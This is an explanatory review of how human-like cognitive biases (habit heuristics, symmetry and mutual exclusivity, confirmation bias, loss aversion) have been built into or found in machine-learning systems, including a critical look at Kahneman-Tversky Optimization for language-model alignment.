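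In one example, the user has just had a book put on the table when the assistant hears only "Could you switch on". The lamp fits reading best, and this user often turns on a light after handling something to read. The lamp scores 0.42, the television 0.24 and the microwave 0.19, so the assistant turns on the lamp without asking.

To recognise such habits, the assistant describes objects by attributes that people commonly give them, such as "emits light" or "has a cover". It groups attributes that often occur together into concepts, then looks for concepts that tend to follow one another in the user's history. A habit involving books and lamps can therefore carry over to newspapers and chandeliers.

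Fu and Sridharan tested the assistant in a simulated home with 66 objects. They asked five people about their routines and wrote ten sessions of commands for each person. From these they made 3,000 vague commands at four levels of vagueness, from "fruit" instead of "apple" to just "it". The table shows how often each system chose the right object when it was not allowed to ask, averaged over the four levels.

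| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice after the logical filter | 9.6% |
| All three scores, with habits recorded by type of object | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.1, with the user's history | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, with the history and the logical filter | 35.9% |
| Full system without patterns of what follows what | 46.8% |
| Full system without the logical filter | 49.0% |
| Full system | 62.7% |

When the systems could ask for clarification, the full system did so about 27 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 about 46 per cent. When they answered, the full system was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.1 alone and 46 per cent for GPT-5.1 with the filter.

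Fu and Sridharan credit the result to simple heuristics together with the hierarchy of attributes and concepts. Their comparisons suggest that the hierarchy accounts for most of it. The version that recorded habits by type of object kept the logical filter and the weighted sum of three scores, but it did worse than GPT-5.1. Accuracy rose only when the system could generalise from one object to another and learn which actions follow which. They call the weighted sum a form of tallying, but its weights come from training data, so it is closer to a small regression. However, the exact weights mattered little, since accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point over a range of them.

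The test also suited the system, because Fu and Sridharan wrote the sessions so that each user's preferences were consistent and clearly different from other users', to ensure that a user's history would be useful. People's preferences in real households are less orderly. When the assistant used the wrong person's history, its accuracy fell to 16 per cent, below the 26 per cent it achieved with no history, so it could do badly in a home where it can't tell who is speaking. GPT-5.1 was the only language model in the comparison, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. A fairer test would give a current model the same concepts and patterns, to see whether the rest of the system still improves the results.

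## Symmetry and mutual exclusivity: illogical inferences that can speed up learning

Recency, tallying and take-the-best all ignore information. People also draw conclusions that the information doesn't support. After learning "if p, then q", they often also infer "if q, then p" (symmetry bias) and "if not p, then not q" (mutual exclusivity bias). Some researchers have built both biases into classifiers, hoping the classifiers would learn faster from few examples.

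*A machine learning model with human cognitive biases* (Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa, 2018) gives the example of rain and wet ground. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100 and wets the ground every time, and a sprinkler wets it on 20 of the other 80 days. "If it rained, the ground is wet" is then always right. "If the ground is wet, it rained" is right on only 20 of the 40 wet days, and "if it didn't rain, the ground is dry" is right on 60 of the 80 days without rain.

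Such inferences are often correct in conversation. When a mother tells her son that he can't play if he doesn't tidy his room, he concludes that he can play if he does, which she almost certainly meant but didn't say.

### Why they may help a child learn words

A child who sees a hippopotamus and hears its name must also learn to go from the name to the animal. This reverse inference is called symmetry. Mutual exclusivity stops the child from also calling an elephant a hippopotamus.

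*Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (Gandhi and Lake, 2019) describes a classic test from 1988. A child sees a cup and an unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asks for the "dax". Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object, apparently assuming that the cup cannot have a second name. With this assumption, a child who can name eight of the ten objects in a room has only two candidates for a new word. The assumption is sometimes wrong, since a Dalmatian is also a dog, and children eventually have to override it.

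*One Function One Tool?*, a review of research on people and other animals, cites an experiment suggesting that children's mutual exclusivity bias is not only a preference for new things. The children handled both objects beforehand, to make them equally noticeable, and still showed the bias.

The child's choice is also a reasonable bet. In *Deep daxes* (2020), Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda treat the choice as Bayesian inference about what a speaker means. Someone who wanted the cup would probably have said "cup". Suppose people use a word the child doesn't know 5 per cent of the time when they want the cup, and always when they want the unfamiliar object. If the speaker is equally likely to want either, the chance that "dax" means the unfamiliar object is 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95 per cent. In a bilingual home where people call the cup by a word the child hasn't learned yet half the time, the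 chance falls to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. Cacioli notes in *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) that bilingual children do show a weaker bias.

"Mutual exclusivity" here refers both to the rule that each object has only one name, which the dax test depends on, and to the rule that each name applies to only one kind of object, which the elephant example depends on. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024) lists them as separate biases that a designer can train separately or together. The formula below implements something like the rule in the elephant example, so its results are not evidence about the dax test.

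### The loosely symmetric formula

Shuji Shinohara and colleagues proposed the loosely symmetric model in 2007. Tatsuji Takahashi, whose group later analysed the risk-sensitive satisficing rule, helped to develop it. Let a be the number of cases with both p and q, b those with p only, c those with q only, and d those with neither. The ordinary probability of q given p is a/(a + b). The loosely symmetric version is

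[a + bd/(b + d)] / [a + b + ac/(a + c) + bd/(b + d)].

The term bd/(b + d) counts some of the "neither" cases as support for the link between p and q, and ac/(a + c) counts some of the cases with q alone as evidence against it. A rigidly symmetric version counts all the cases of both kinds, which gives (a + d)/(a + b + c + d). For the rain example, a = 20, b = 0, c = 20 and d = 60.

| Inference | True frequency | Loosely symmetric | Rigidly symmetric |
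|---|---|---|---|
| It rained, so the ground is wet | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The ground is wet, so it rained | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| It didn't rain, so the ground is dry | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The loose formula brings the three figures closer together without making them equal. According to *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases* (Manome, Shinohara and colleagues, 2021), it accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in people's average judgments of how strongly two events are linked, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary probability and 72 per cent for the rigid version. But it also makes a rule that never fails seem to fail a third of the time, so a machine needs a reason to use it beyond its fit with human judgments.

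*Necessity and Possibility of the Symmetry Bias* (Nakano and Shinohara, 2008) argued that symmetry is indispensable for creative thinking and for grasping unfamiliar ideas, and tested an agent on a two-option bandit problem. If p is "choosing option A" and q is "winning", the formula counts some of option B's losses in A's favour. That makes some sense with two options, because losses from one make the other relatively more attractive. *Application of Human Cognitive Bias to Nonstationary N-armed Bandit Problems* (Oyo, Kohno and Takahashi, 2011) reported that the formula did very well with two options but lacked a general application.

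### A spam filter with both biases

Taniguchi and colleagues put the formula into naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words, once for spam and once for legitimate mail, and compares the results. Suppose a word appears in 80 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail. For spam, a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, so the biased probability is

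(0.8 + 0.164) / (1 + 0.089 + 0.164) = 0.77.

For legitimate mail, swapping a with c and b with d gives 0.21. With the bias, the word makes spam only about 3.7 times as likely, rather than 8 times, so the inference here is more cautious.

The same is true of any word that is more common in one kind of mail. The formula adds the same amount, bd/(b + d), to both numerators and leaves the denominators equal, which always brings the ratio closer to 1. Rare words lose almost all their influence. For example, a word in 8 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail also has an ordinary ratio of 8, but a biased ratio of only 1.1. This caution doesn't decrease as data accumulate, so it has the same weakness as an anchor with a fixed weight.

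Caution may suit naive Bayes because the method treats words as independent, a reason unrelated to human thinking. If "casino" and "slot" always appear together and each has a ratio of 8, the second word adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios to get 64. The biased version gets about 13, which is much closer to the correct 8.

Taniguchi and colleagues used two public email collections, SpamAssassin (3,900 legitimate messages and 1,897 spam) and Ling-Spam (2,412 legitimate and 481 spam). They compared seven classifiers: naive Bayes, two biased versions of it (basic and enhanced), a support vector machine, a small neural network, logistic regression and a random forest. Some training sets had equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, from 40 to 240. In others, 38 or 17 per cent of the messages were spam. For the most unbalanced sets, they fixed one kind at 25 or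 100 messages and increased the other to 240.

The enhanced version did best overall on the F-measure, a combined accuracy score that is high only if a filter catches most spam and most of what it flags is spam. The basic version also beat plain naive Bayes in the first set of experiments. But with only 25 spam messages to learn from, it became worse at recognising spam as the researchers added legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes did not have this problem, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

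The enhanced version fixed it by using word density, a word's share of all the word occurrences in its class. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't come from human cognition. It can also make the formula less cautious than plain naive Bayes instead of more. If the word in the example is eight times as dense in spam as in legitimate mail, the enhanced formula gives a ratio of about 24, three times that of plain naive Bayes. The experiments didn't test naive Bayes with word density but without the human biases, so they can't show how much the biases contributed to the best results.

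The other comparisons are less convincing. The researchers set all three naive Bayes classifiers to treat spam and legitimate mail as equally likely in advance. They describe no similar correction for the other four, although giving more weight to the rarer class is a standard remedy for unbalanced data. Plain naive Bayes also performed fairly well on unbalanced data, which suggests that the equal starting probabilities account for much of the resistance to imbalance. The support vector machine used a Gaussian kernel, although a linear one is more usual for text. The researchers chose each classifier's settings "after some trials", but don't say whether they kept the test messages out of those trials. The experiments support the claim that the formula can improve naive Bayes on small samples, but they don't show that classifiers with human biases outperform good modern ones.

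### Classifying by prototypes

Manome and colleagues applied the formula to learning vector quantization, which stores one or more typical examples, called prototypes, for each class. It assigns a new item to the class of the nearest prototype and then adjusts the prototypes. Their version uses the formula to calculate confidence in each prototype, and moves a prototype less when confidence is high. If it misclassifies an item despite high confidence, it stores that item as another prototype. Similarly, a child who knows only red apples would add green apples as a second type instead of averaging the two colors.

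The table shows average accuracy on four standard datasets after 30 passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Loosely symmetric | Rigidly symmetric | Best of three existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Iris | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| Ionosphere | 87.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Sonar | 83.3% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

The new method performs about as well as the best existing one each time. Its practical advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate or the number of prototypes, though they still have to set a confidence threshold.

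Only a separate test, in which each method saw every example once, included a version with ordinary probabilities and no human bias. The biased versions learned faster in that test. With one prototype per class, they reached high accuracy from few examples only on Glass and Iris. Manome and colleagues speculate that human biases suit features people can understand, such as petal size, better than radar or sonar signals. They also offer a more mechanical explanation, that the biased versions update their confidence in several classes after each example, while the unbiased version updates its confidence in only one. Their main aim was to model human learning, and they accept that they have no evidence yet that people learn this way.

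### Why standard networks learn the opposite

Gandhi and Lake gave neural networks a version of the dax test. They paired 100 words with 100 objects, one to one, and trained each network on 90 of the pairs. Then they presented the other ten words and measured how much probability the network assigned to the ten objects left out of the training pairs. A learner that had learned the one-to-one pattern would assign all of the probability to those ten objects, while an untrained network assigns them about 10 per cent.

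They tried more than 400 networks with different designs and training settings, and none learned the pattern. Almost all ended up giving the new objects little or no probability, so they had learned to match new words with familiar objects. This happens because the usual training goal rewards a network for giving the correct object as much probability as possible, and in training the correct object is always one of the 90. Any probability left on the other ten lowers the score. Thousands of further one-to-one examples didn't help in informal tests, since they also train the network to give the new objects no probability.

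This matters when new categories keep appearing. Gandhi and Lake fed a network images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, with some classes much more common than others. After about 9,000 images, the network gave unseen classes less than 5 per cent of the probability, although the actual chance that the next image belonged to a new class stayed above 5 per cent until about 112,000 images.

They also tested a remedy on handwritten characters. Whenever an image came from a new class, an oracle flagged it, and a bonus raised the scores of all the unseen classes. A bonus of 5, which multiplies the odds of those classes by about 148, reduced the network's error on these images. The improvement was almost guaranteed, because the oracle had already ruled out every familiar class. A real system would have to detect new classes itself, and a mistake would make it less likely to choose the right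 answer.

Other designs build in the preference more directly. *Deep daxes* found that mutual exclusivity can come from a suitable training penalty or from reasoning about the speaker when the network chooses an object. The second method can leave the trained network unchanged, but that also means it doesn't speed up training.

### Acquiring the biases through training

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed that a standard network can acquire human-like biases from its training. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Their network was a small transformer, the design used in today's language models.

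In one experiment, 29 people guessed, without any examples, which sequences of coloured circles should go with seven made-up instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". The researchers then trained the network on answers like these, changing the words and colours each time so that it had to learn the patterns behind the answers.

| Pattern in the answers | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer for each instruction (mutual exclusivity) | 93.1% | 99.0% |
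| Circles in the same order as the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| One circle for each word | 62.1% | 66.0% |

Lake and Baroni conclude that the biases were "induced from data" and not inherent in the network's design. This answers part of Gandhi and Lake's challenge. But because the network had learned from people who already had the biases, the result shows that designers can train a network to have them without showing that the biases are useful.

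In a second experiment, where instructions had correct answers, two of these biases caused errors. Some words stood for functions, such as "repeat three times", but people sometimes matched them to a single circle. People were right 80.7 per cent of the time. To imitate them, the researchers trained the network on 100,000 small tasks in which about 20 per cent of the target answers came from human-like shortcuts instead of the rules. The network was then right 82.4 per cent of the time and made similar kinds of mistakes. This helps a psychologist predict people's answers, but a designer who wants correct answers would leave the shortcuts out.

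The gains on machine-learning benchmarks came without using human answers. In the SCAN benchmark, a network must turn commands into actions. It sees "jump" only on its own during training and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice". A network with ordinary training failed on 99.3 per cent of these commands, while one trained by meta-learning failed on 0.2 per cent. During meta-learning, the researchers repeatedly swapped the meanings of words, so the network had to infer them from examples. This network still failed every time the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training. The training tasks therefore act as a structural prior, and designers have to choose ones that resemble the eventual use.

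### Newer models

*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that handle both images and text can locate the "dax" in computer-generated rooms containing familiar toys and one invented object. It counts only cases where the model had correctly identified the familiar toys. The score compares how often a model chose the new object with how often it chose a familiar one, and the table converts this into the share of those choices in which the model correctly chose the new object.

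| Model | One familiar toy | Two familiar toys |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |

Thai and colleagues emphasise how sharply the scores fall when they add a second toy. Random choice would produce much of that fall, and CogVLM stays well above chance. The other models show little or no mutual exclusivity. Gemini gave no location nearly 90 per cent of the time, so its figures rest on few answers. All the models did better when the prompt listed the objects as, for example, a dog, a cat and a dax. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

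Resistance to a second name is sometimes a fault. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave invented names to 90 objects, including ordinary ones such as a chair, and showed each model a picture of the object with its new name. All five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the new names least for familiar objects and most for wholly invented ones. This resembles mutual exclusivity, but the models had just been shown the object's new name, so they didn't need to guess it. They also applied new names too widely, accepting altered versions of an object that people rejected.

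Models that learn from text alone may favour repetition over mutual exclusivity. Cacioli trained 45 small language models on transcripts of adults talking to children. The test sentences mentioned two things, such as a ball and a cup, identified one as the ball, and then prompted the model to name "this". Mutual exclusivity favours "cup", but naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model's size and training. Adults talking to children often repeat a noun such as "ball" within three sentences. Cacioli suggests that a model may need objects to attach names to. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneată, Nortje and colleagues, 2025) supports this, reporting the bias in models trained on speech and images, though it was generally weaker in bilingual models. But Cacioli's largest model had only 33.5 million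 parameters, and nobody has yet compared the same design with and without images.

Language models can also lack symmetry where it would be correct. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Models trained in the usual way, by predicting the next word, almost never identified the director from the film, even though their training had included many other facts in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to learning text in one order, not to misunderstanding how relations reverse.

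Training models to fill in hidden words raised accuracy on these reversed questions to 86 per cent in one model and 45 per cent in another, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the director's name. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found signs that the models stored the two directions as separate facts rather than learning a general rule of symmetry.

A general habit of reversing statements would create its own errors. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid reversal. If Barrington directed the film, the film's director is Barrington. But a dog need not be a Dalmatian, even though every Dalmatian is a dog. A designer can safely build in symmetry for relations known to be one-to-one, such as the one between a person and their passport number. For causes and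 categories, the program has to learn each direction from evidence.

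## Unequal treatment of gains and losses: confirmation bias and loss aversion

When people learn by trial and error, they tend to revise their estimates more after a pleasant surprise than after an equally large disappointment. Psychologists call this positivity bias. When people weigh a risk, however, they usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, which is loss aversion. The two biases can coexist because positivity bias affects how fast an estimate changes, while loss aversion affects how much an outcome matters.

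### Two learning rates

A simple learning program keeps an estimate V of each option's average reward. After a reward R, it moves V a fixed share of the way toward R. That share is the learning rate. Positivity bias needs two rates, α⁺ and α⁻, with α⁺ the larger:

new V = V + α⁺ × (R − V) if R is above V

new V = V + α⁻ × (R − V) if R is below V

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A success raises the estimate by α⁺(1 − V), and a failure lowers it by α⁻V. The estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall, so that pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V. Solving for V gives

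V = pα⁺ / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻].

Equal rates give V = p, the correct answer. Otherwise only the ratio of the rates matters.

| True chance of reward | Estimate if α⁺ is three times α⁻ | Estimate if α⁻ is three times α⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Positivity bias makes every option look better than it is and changes the gaps between them. The two poor options end up 0.18 apart instead of 0.1, and the two good ones only 0.04 apart. A bias toward bad news makes every option look worse and separates the good options more than the poor ones.

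The gap matters if the agent chooses with some randomness. Under a common rule called softmax, the agent picks the option with the higher estimate with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/temperature)), where a higher temperature means more random choices. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with correct estimates picks the better option 73 per cent of the time in either pair. An agent with positivity bias and the settled estimates above does so 86 per cent of the time in the poor pair but only 60 per cent in the good pair.

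In *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer (2013) compared simulated agents that learned more from gains, more from losses, or equally from both. The gain learner did best when the options gave a reward 10 and 20 per cent of the time, and the loss learner did best at 80 and 90 per cent. So neither bias is a good default for a designer who doesn't know whether rewards will be common or rare.

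Positivity bias also makes an agent overvalue gambles. If an option always pays 0.5, it produces no surprises once the agent has learned its value, so the agent's estimate stays at 0.5. If a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.3 and α⁺ is three times α⁻, the estimate settles at 0.56. The agent therefore prefers the gamble and earns 0.2 less per choice on average than it would from the certain option. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024) reports a similar link in people. Those who learn more from bad surprises than from good ones tend to avoid risk, and those with the opposite pattern tend to seek it.

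### When the agent sees both outcomes

In tasks that also show people what the rejected option would have paid, they learn more from bad news about that option than from good news. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) treats this pattern and the stronger learning from good news about the chosen option as a single confirmation bias, a larger update after any outcome that supports the choice just made. The evidence in people is not fully settled. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran) warns that a tendency to repeat earlier choices is easily confused with unequal learning.

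Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, found the same pattern in language models. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. This effect reversed for the option they did not choose, and it disappeared when the task did not present the outcomes as results of their own choices. Idealised agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning behaved similarly, so imitation of human text may not be the only cause.

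Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether confirmation bias increases reward. Their simulated agent repeatedly chose between two options, saw the outcomes of both, and used one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones. The simulations covered 45 pairs of reward probabilities and runs of 4 to 1,024 trials. The comparison agent averaged all past rewards, which is the best method when the probabilities are stable and the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate.

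With no randomness in the choices, averaging won by about 0.2 per cent in the longest runs. With softmax choices, the biased agent earned more:

| Softmax temperature | Extra reward with confirmation bias |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% |

The researchers picked the best pair of learning rates for each temperature, so these gains are for a well-tuned bias. The advantage over an unbiased agent with a single learning rate also held when the probabilities reversed during the run or drifted gradually. It disappeared in the shortest runs and when choices became almost random.

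The explanation is again a wider gap between the two options' values, but confirmation bias widens it for good options as well as poor ones. If b is the ratio of the two rates, the value of the option that the agent usually chooses settles near bp/(bp + 1 − p), and the value of the other settles near p/[p + b(1 − p)]. With b = 3, an agent that prefers the 0.9 option to the 0.8 option values them at 0.96 and 0.57. For options of 0.2 and 0.1, the values are 0.43 and 0.04.

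The same arithmetic can preserve a mistake. If an unlucky start leads the agent to prefer the 0.8 option, it values that option at 0.92 and the better one at 0.75, so it has no reason to switch. Lefebvre and colleagues worked out when this trap appears for an agent that always picks the higher estimate. With p₁ for the better option and p₂ for the worse, the critical ratio is

b = √{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]}.

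This is 9 for options of 0.9 and 0.1, but only 1.5 for options of 0.9 and 0.8. So agents are most likely to get stuck when the options are similar, which is also when a mistake does the least harm.

A change in the environment can set the same trap. Suppose an agent with b = 3 prefers an option that pays off 80 per cent of the time to one that pays off 50 per cent, and the first then falls to 20 per cent. Its estimate of the first option drifts down to 0.43, but it values the other at only 0.25, so it stays until a lucky run for the rejected option makes it switch. An unbiased agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would on average reach the switching point in about seven trials. The first sign of a change is usually a series of disappointments. In simulations with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) found that a low rate for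 bad surprises tended to help in a stable task but that a higher one worked better when rewards changed.

A programmer can usually reduce the noise in a machine's choices directly, by lowering the softmax temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. Random choices can be useful for exploration, but Lefebvre and colleagues' agent saw both payouts whatever it chose, so it learned nothing extra from them. Their result is a plausible reason for people to have the bias, since people can't switch off the noise in their own decisions, but it gives an engineer much less reason to copy it. The bias can also cause problems when other parts of a system use the estimates. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) notes that it produces over-optimistic expectations of reward, which would mislead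 a program that uses them to set a budget, for example.

### Groups of biased learners

In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) extended the model to agents that see every other agent's choices and rewards. Each agent chose between two options that gave a reward of +1 or −1. It gave more weight to successes of the option it had just chosen and to failures of the other one. The better and worse options succeeded 30 and 10 per cent of the time in a poor environment, 60 and 40 in a mixed one, and 90 and 70 in a rich one.

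With a ratio of 3, biased groups of up to 20 agents earned more than unbiased groups, except for groups of fewer than four in the rich environment and a lone agent in the mixed one. A lone agent sees only its own results, so it has an ordinary positivity bias, which makes good options harder to tell apart, as the formula predicts. In a larger group, some other agent usually tries the rejected option, and the option's failures lower its estimated value.

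Stronger biases improved performance only in larger groups. In the rich environment, biased agents overtook unbiased ones at about two agents with a ratio of 3, but only at four to six agents with a ratio of 9. After 1,000 trials with a ratio of 9, agents in pairs chose the better option 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with 85 per cent for unbiased pairs. Often the pair had polarised, with one agent strongly preferring the better option and the other not. In groups of five, the figures were 84 per cent without bias, 95 per cent with a ratio of 3 and 87 per cent with a ratio of 9. The best ratio was between 2 and 3 in the mixed and rich environments, while in the poor environment performance rose with the bias and then levelled off.

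The researchers' settings limited how often an unbiased agent could choose the better option, and the unbiased agents were already close to that limit. The options' average payouts differed by 0.4 in each environment and the softmax temperature was 0.25, so even an agent that knew the exact averages would choose the better option only 83 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature would raise this to 96 per cent without any bias, about as high as the best biased groups reached. Bergerot and colleagues tested only stable environments with two options and identical agents, and they expect that the bias could be a disadvantage when conditions change.

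### Prospect theory

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. People in this theory judge an outcome z as a gain or loss from a reference point z₀, such as what they have now. The 1992 version gives its subjective value as

(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain

−2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss.

The two numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles, and individuals vary. The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less, which favours caution when people stand to gain and risk-taking when they stand to lose. The 2.25 represents loss aversion. Winning $100 is worth about 58 on this scale and losing $100 about −129, so a typical person would refuse a 50-50 bet between the two. The prize would have to be about $251 to make up for a possible loss of $100. That figure leaves out prospect theory's weighting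 function, which accounts for how people tend to give rare events more weight than their probabilities justify.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Developers usually adjust a trained language model using people's judgments of its answers. A standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. Such pairs are expensive to collect. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat program.

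The method starts from

r = log(answer's probability under the current model / its probability under the reference model),

where the reference model is usually the model before this stage of training. If r is positive, training has made the answer more likely. The value of an answer is then

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The loss to minimise is the average of λ minus the value, using the λ for that answer's label.

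The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the current model would write, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. A model that indiscriminately makes its answers more likely raises z₀ along with r, so it gains little. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero.

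Because σ levels off in both directions, KTO learns little from answers that are far from the reference point. With β at 0.1, an answer 50 units above or below it produces an update less than 3 per cent as large as one at the reference point. DPO still makes a nearly full-strength update on a pair that the model ranks wrongly by the same margin. If the model gives a "good" answer an extremely low probability, the label may be a mistake, and KTO barely changes the model in response. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may therefore also ignore difficult examples that the model needs to learn from, and they expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and have little noise.

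### Results against preference pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad answer for KTO. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against those in the data. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and did not differ significantly from DPO on the four Pythia models.

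Human judges also preferred KTO in a test on Mistral-7B, choosing its answers over the dataset's own in 73 per cent of 214 comparisons, against 62 per cent for DPO. On another open model, Zephyr-β-SFT, KTO scored 53.5 per cent on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while DPO scored 40. But KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31 against 36.5.

KTO also worked without paired answers. The researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good answers for Llama-7B, gave the rest more weight to compensate, and still got better results than with DPO on the full data. This is KTO's clearest practical advantage, because real feedback often arrives as separate, unbalanced labels.

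### How much of prospect theory remains

The default version of KTO keeps less of prospect theory than its name implies.

| Prospect theory | Default KTO |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Kept, as the average r of the model's own answers |
| Diminishing sensitivity, with an exponent of 0.88 | Replaced by σ, because the exponent made training unstable |
| Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | Dropped: λ_D = λ_U = 1 |
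| Overweighting of rare events | Dropped, because people never see a model's full range of answers |

A designer can restore something like loss aversion by raising λ_U above λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several ratios of the two on Zephyr-β-SFT, using equal numbers of good and bad answers. The scores below are percentages on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard).

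| Weight of bad answers relative to good | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.50 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. The setting closest to human loss aversion, 2.00, did worst on two, including BIG-Bench Hard, where the score fell by 22 points. The researchers generally advise giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which if anything is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that giving bad answers more weight may work better for preventing toxic output, where avoiding harm matters more than being helpful.

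When people disagree about an answer, training with this loss function makes it more likely only if s × λ_D is greater than (1 − s) × λ_U, where s is the share of its labels that are good and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad labels. With equal weights, a simple majority is enough. With a human degree of loss aversion, bad labels count 2.25 times as much and the answer needs more than 69 per cent approval. That might suit medical advice, but it would suppress many answers that most people like. The weights depend on the label rather than the outcome, so an answer labelled good keeps the same weight whether it is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that, during training, this differs from prospect theory.

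Removing the reference point from the loss lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 3.6. Letting the penalty for badly ranked answers keep growing, as in DPO, lowered them by 11 and 9.4 points. Removing the curve reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1 per cent. So most of the benefit comes from limiting the influence of extreme examples. Statisticians also do this to protect estimates from outliers, without appealing to psychology.

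Ethayarajh and colleagues argue more broadly that successful training methods work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of "human-aware" losses that includes DPO, and find that losses in this family match or beat two methods outside it, though the differences are significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. But the definition requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward r rises, not loss aversion, so the comparison can't show that loss aversion helps. They also write that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

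### KTO in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use KTO, mainly where labels don't come in pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) adapted it to make reasoning models more factual, citing its tolerance of unbalanced labels. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) used it alongside DPO, but with both KTO weights set to 1, so its training did not include loss aversion.

It no longer stands out in general comparisons. The table gives average scores from *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026). GRPO, the third method, has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

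| Model | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.69 |
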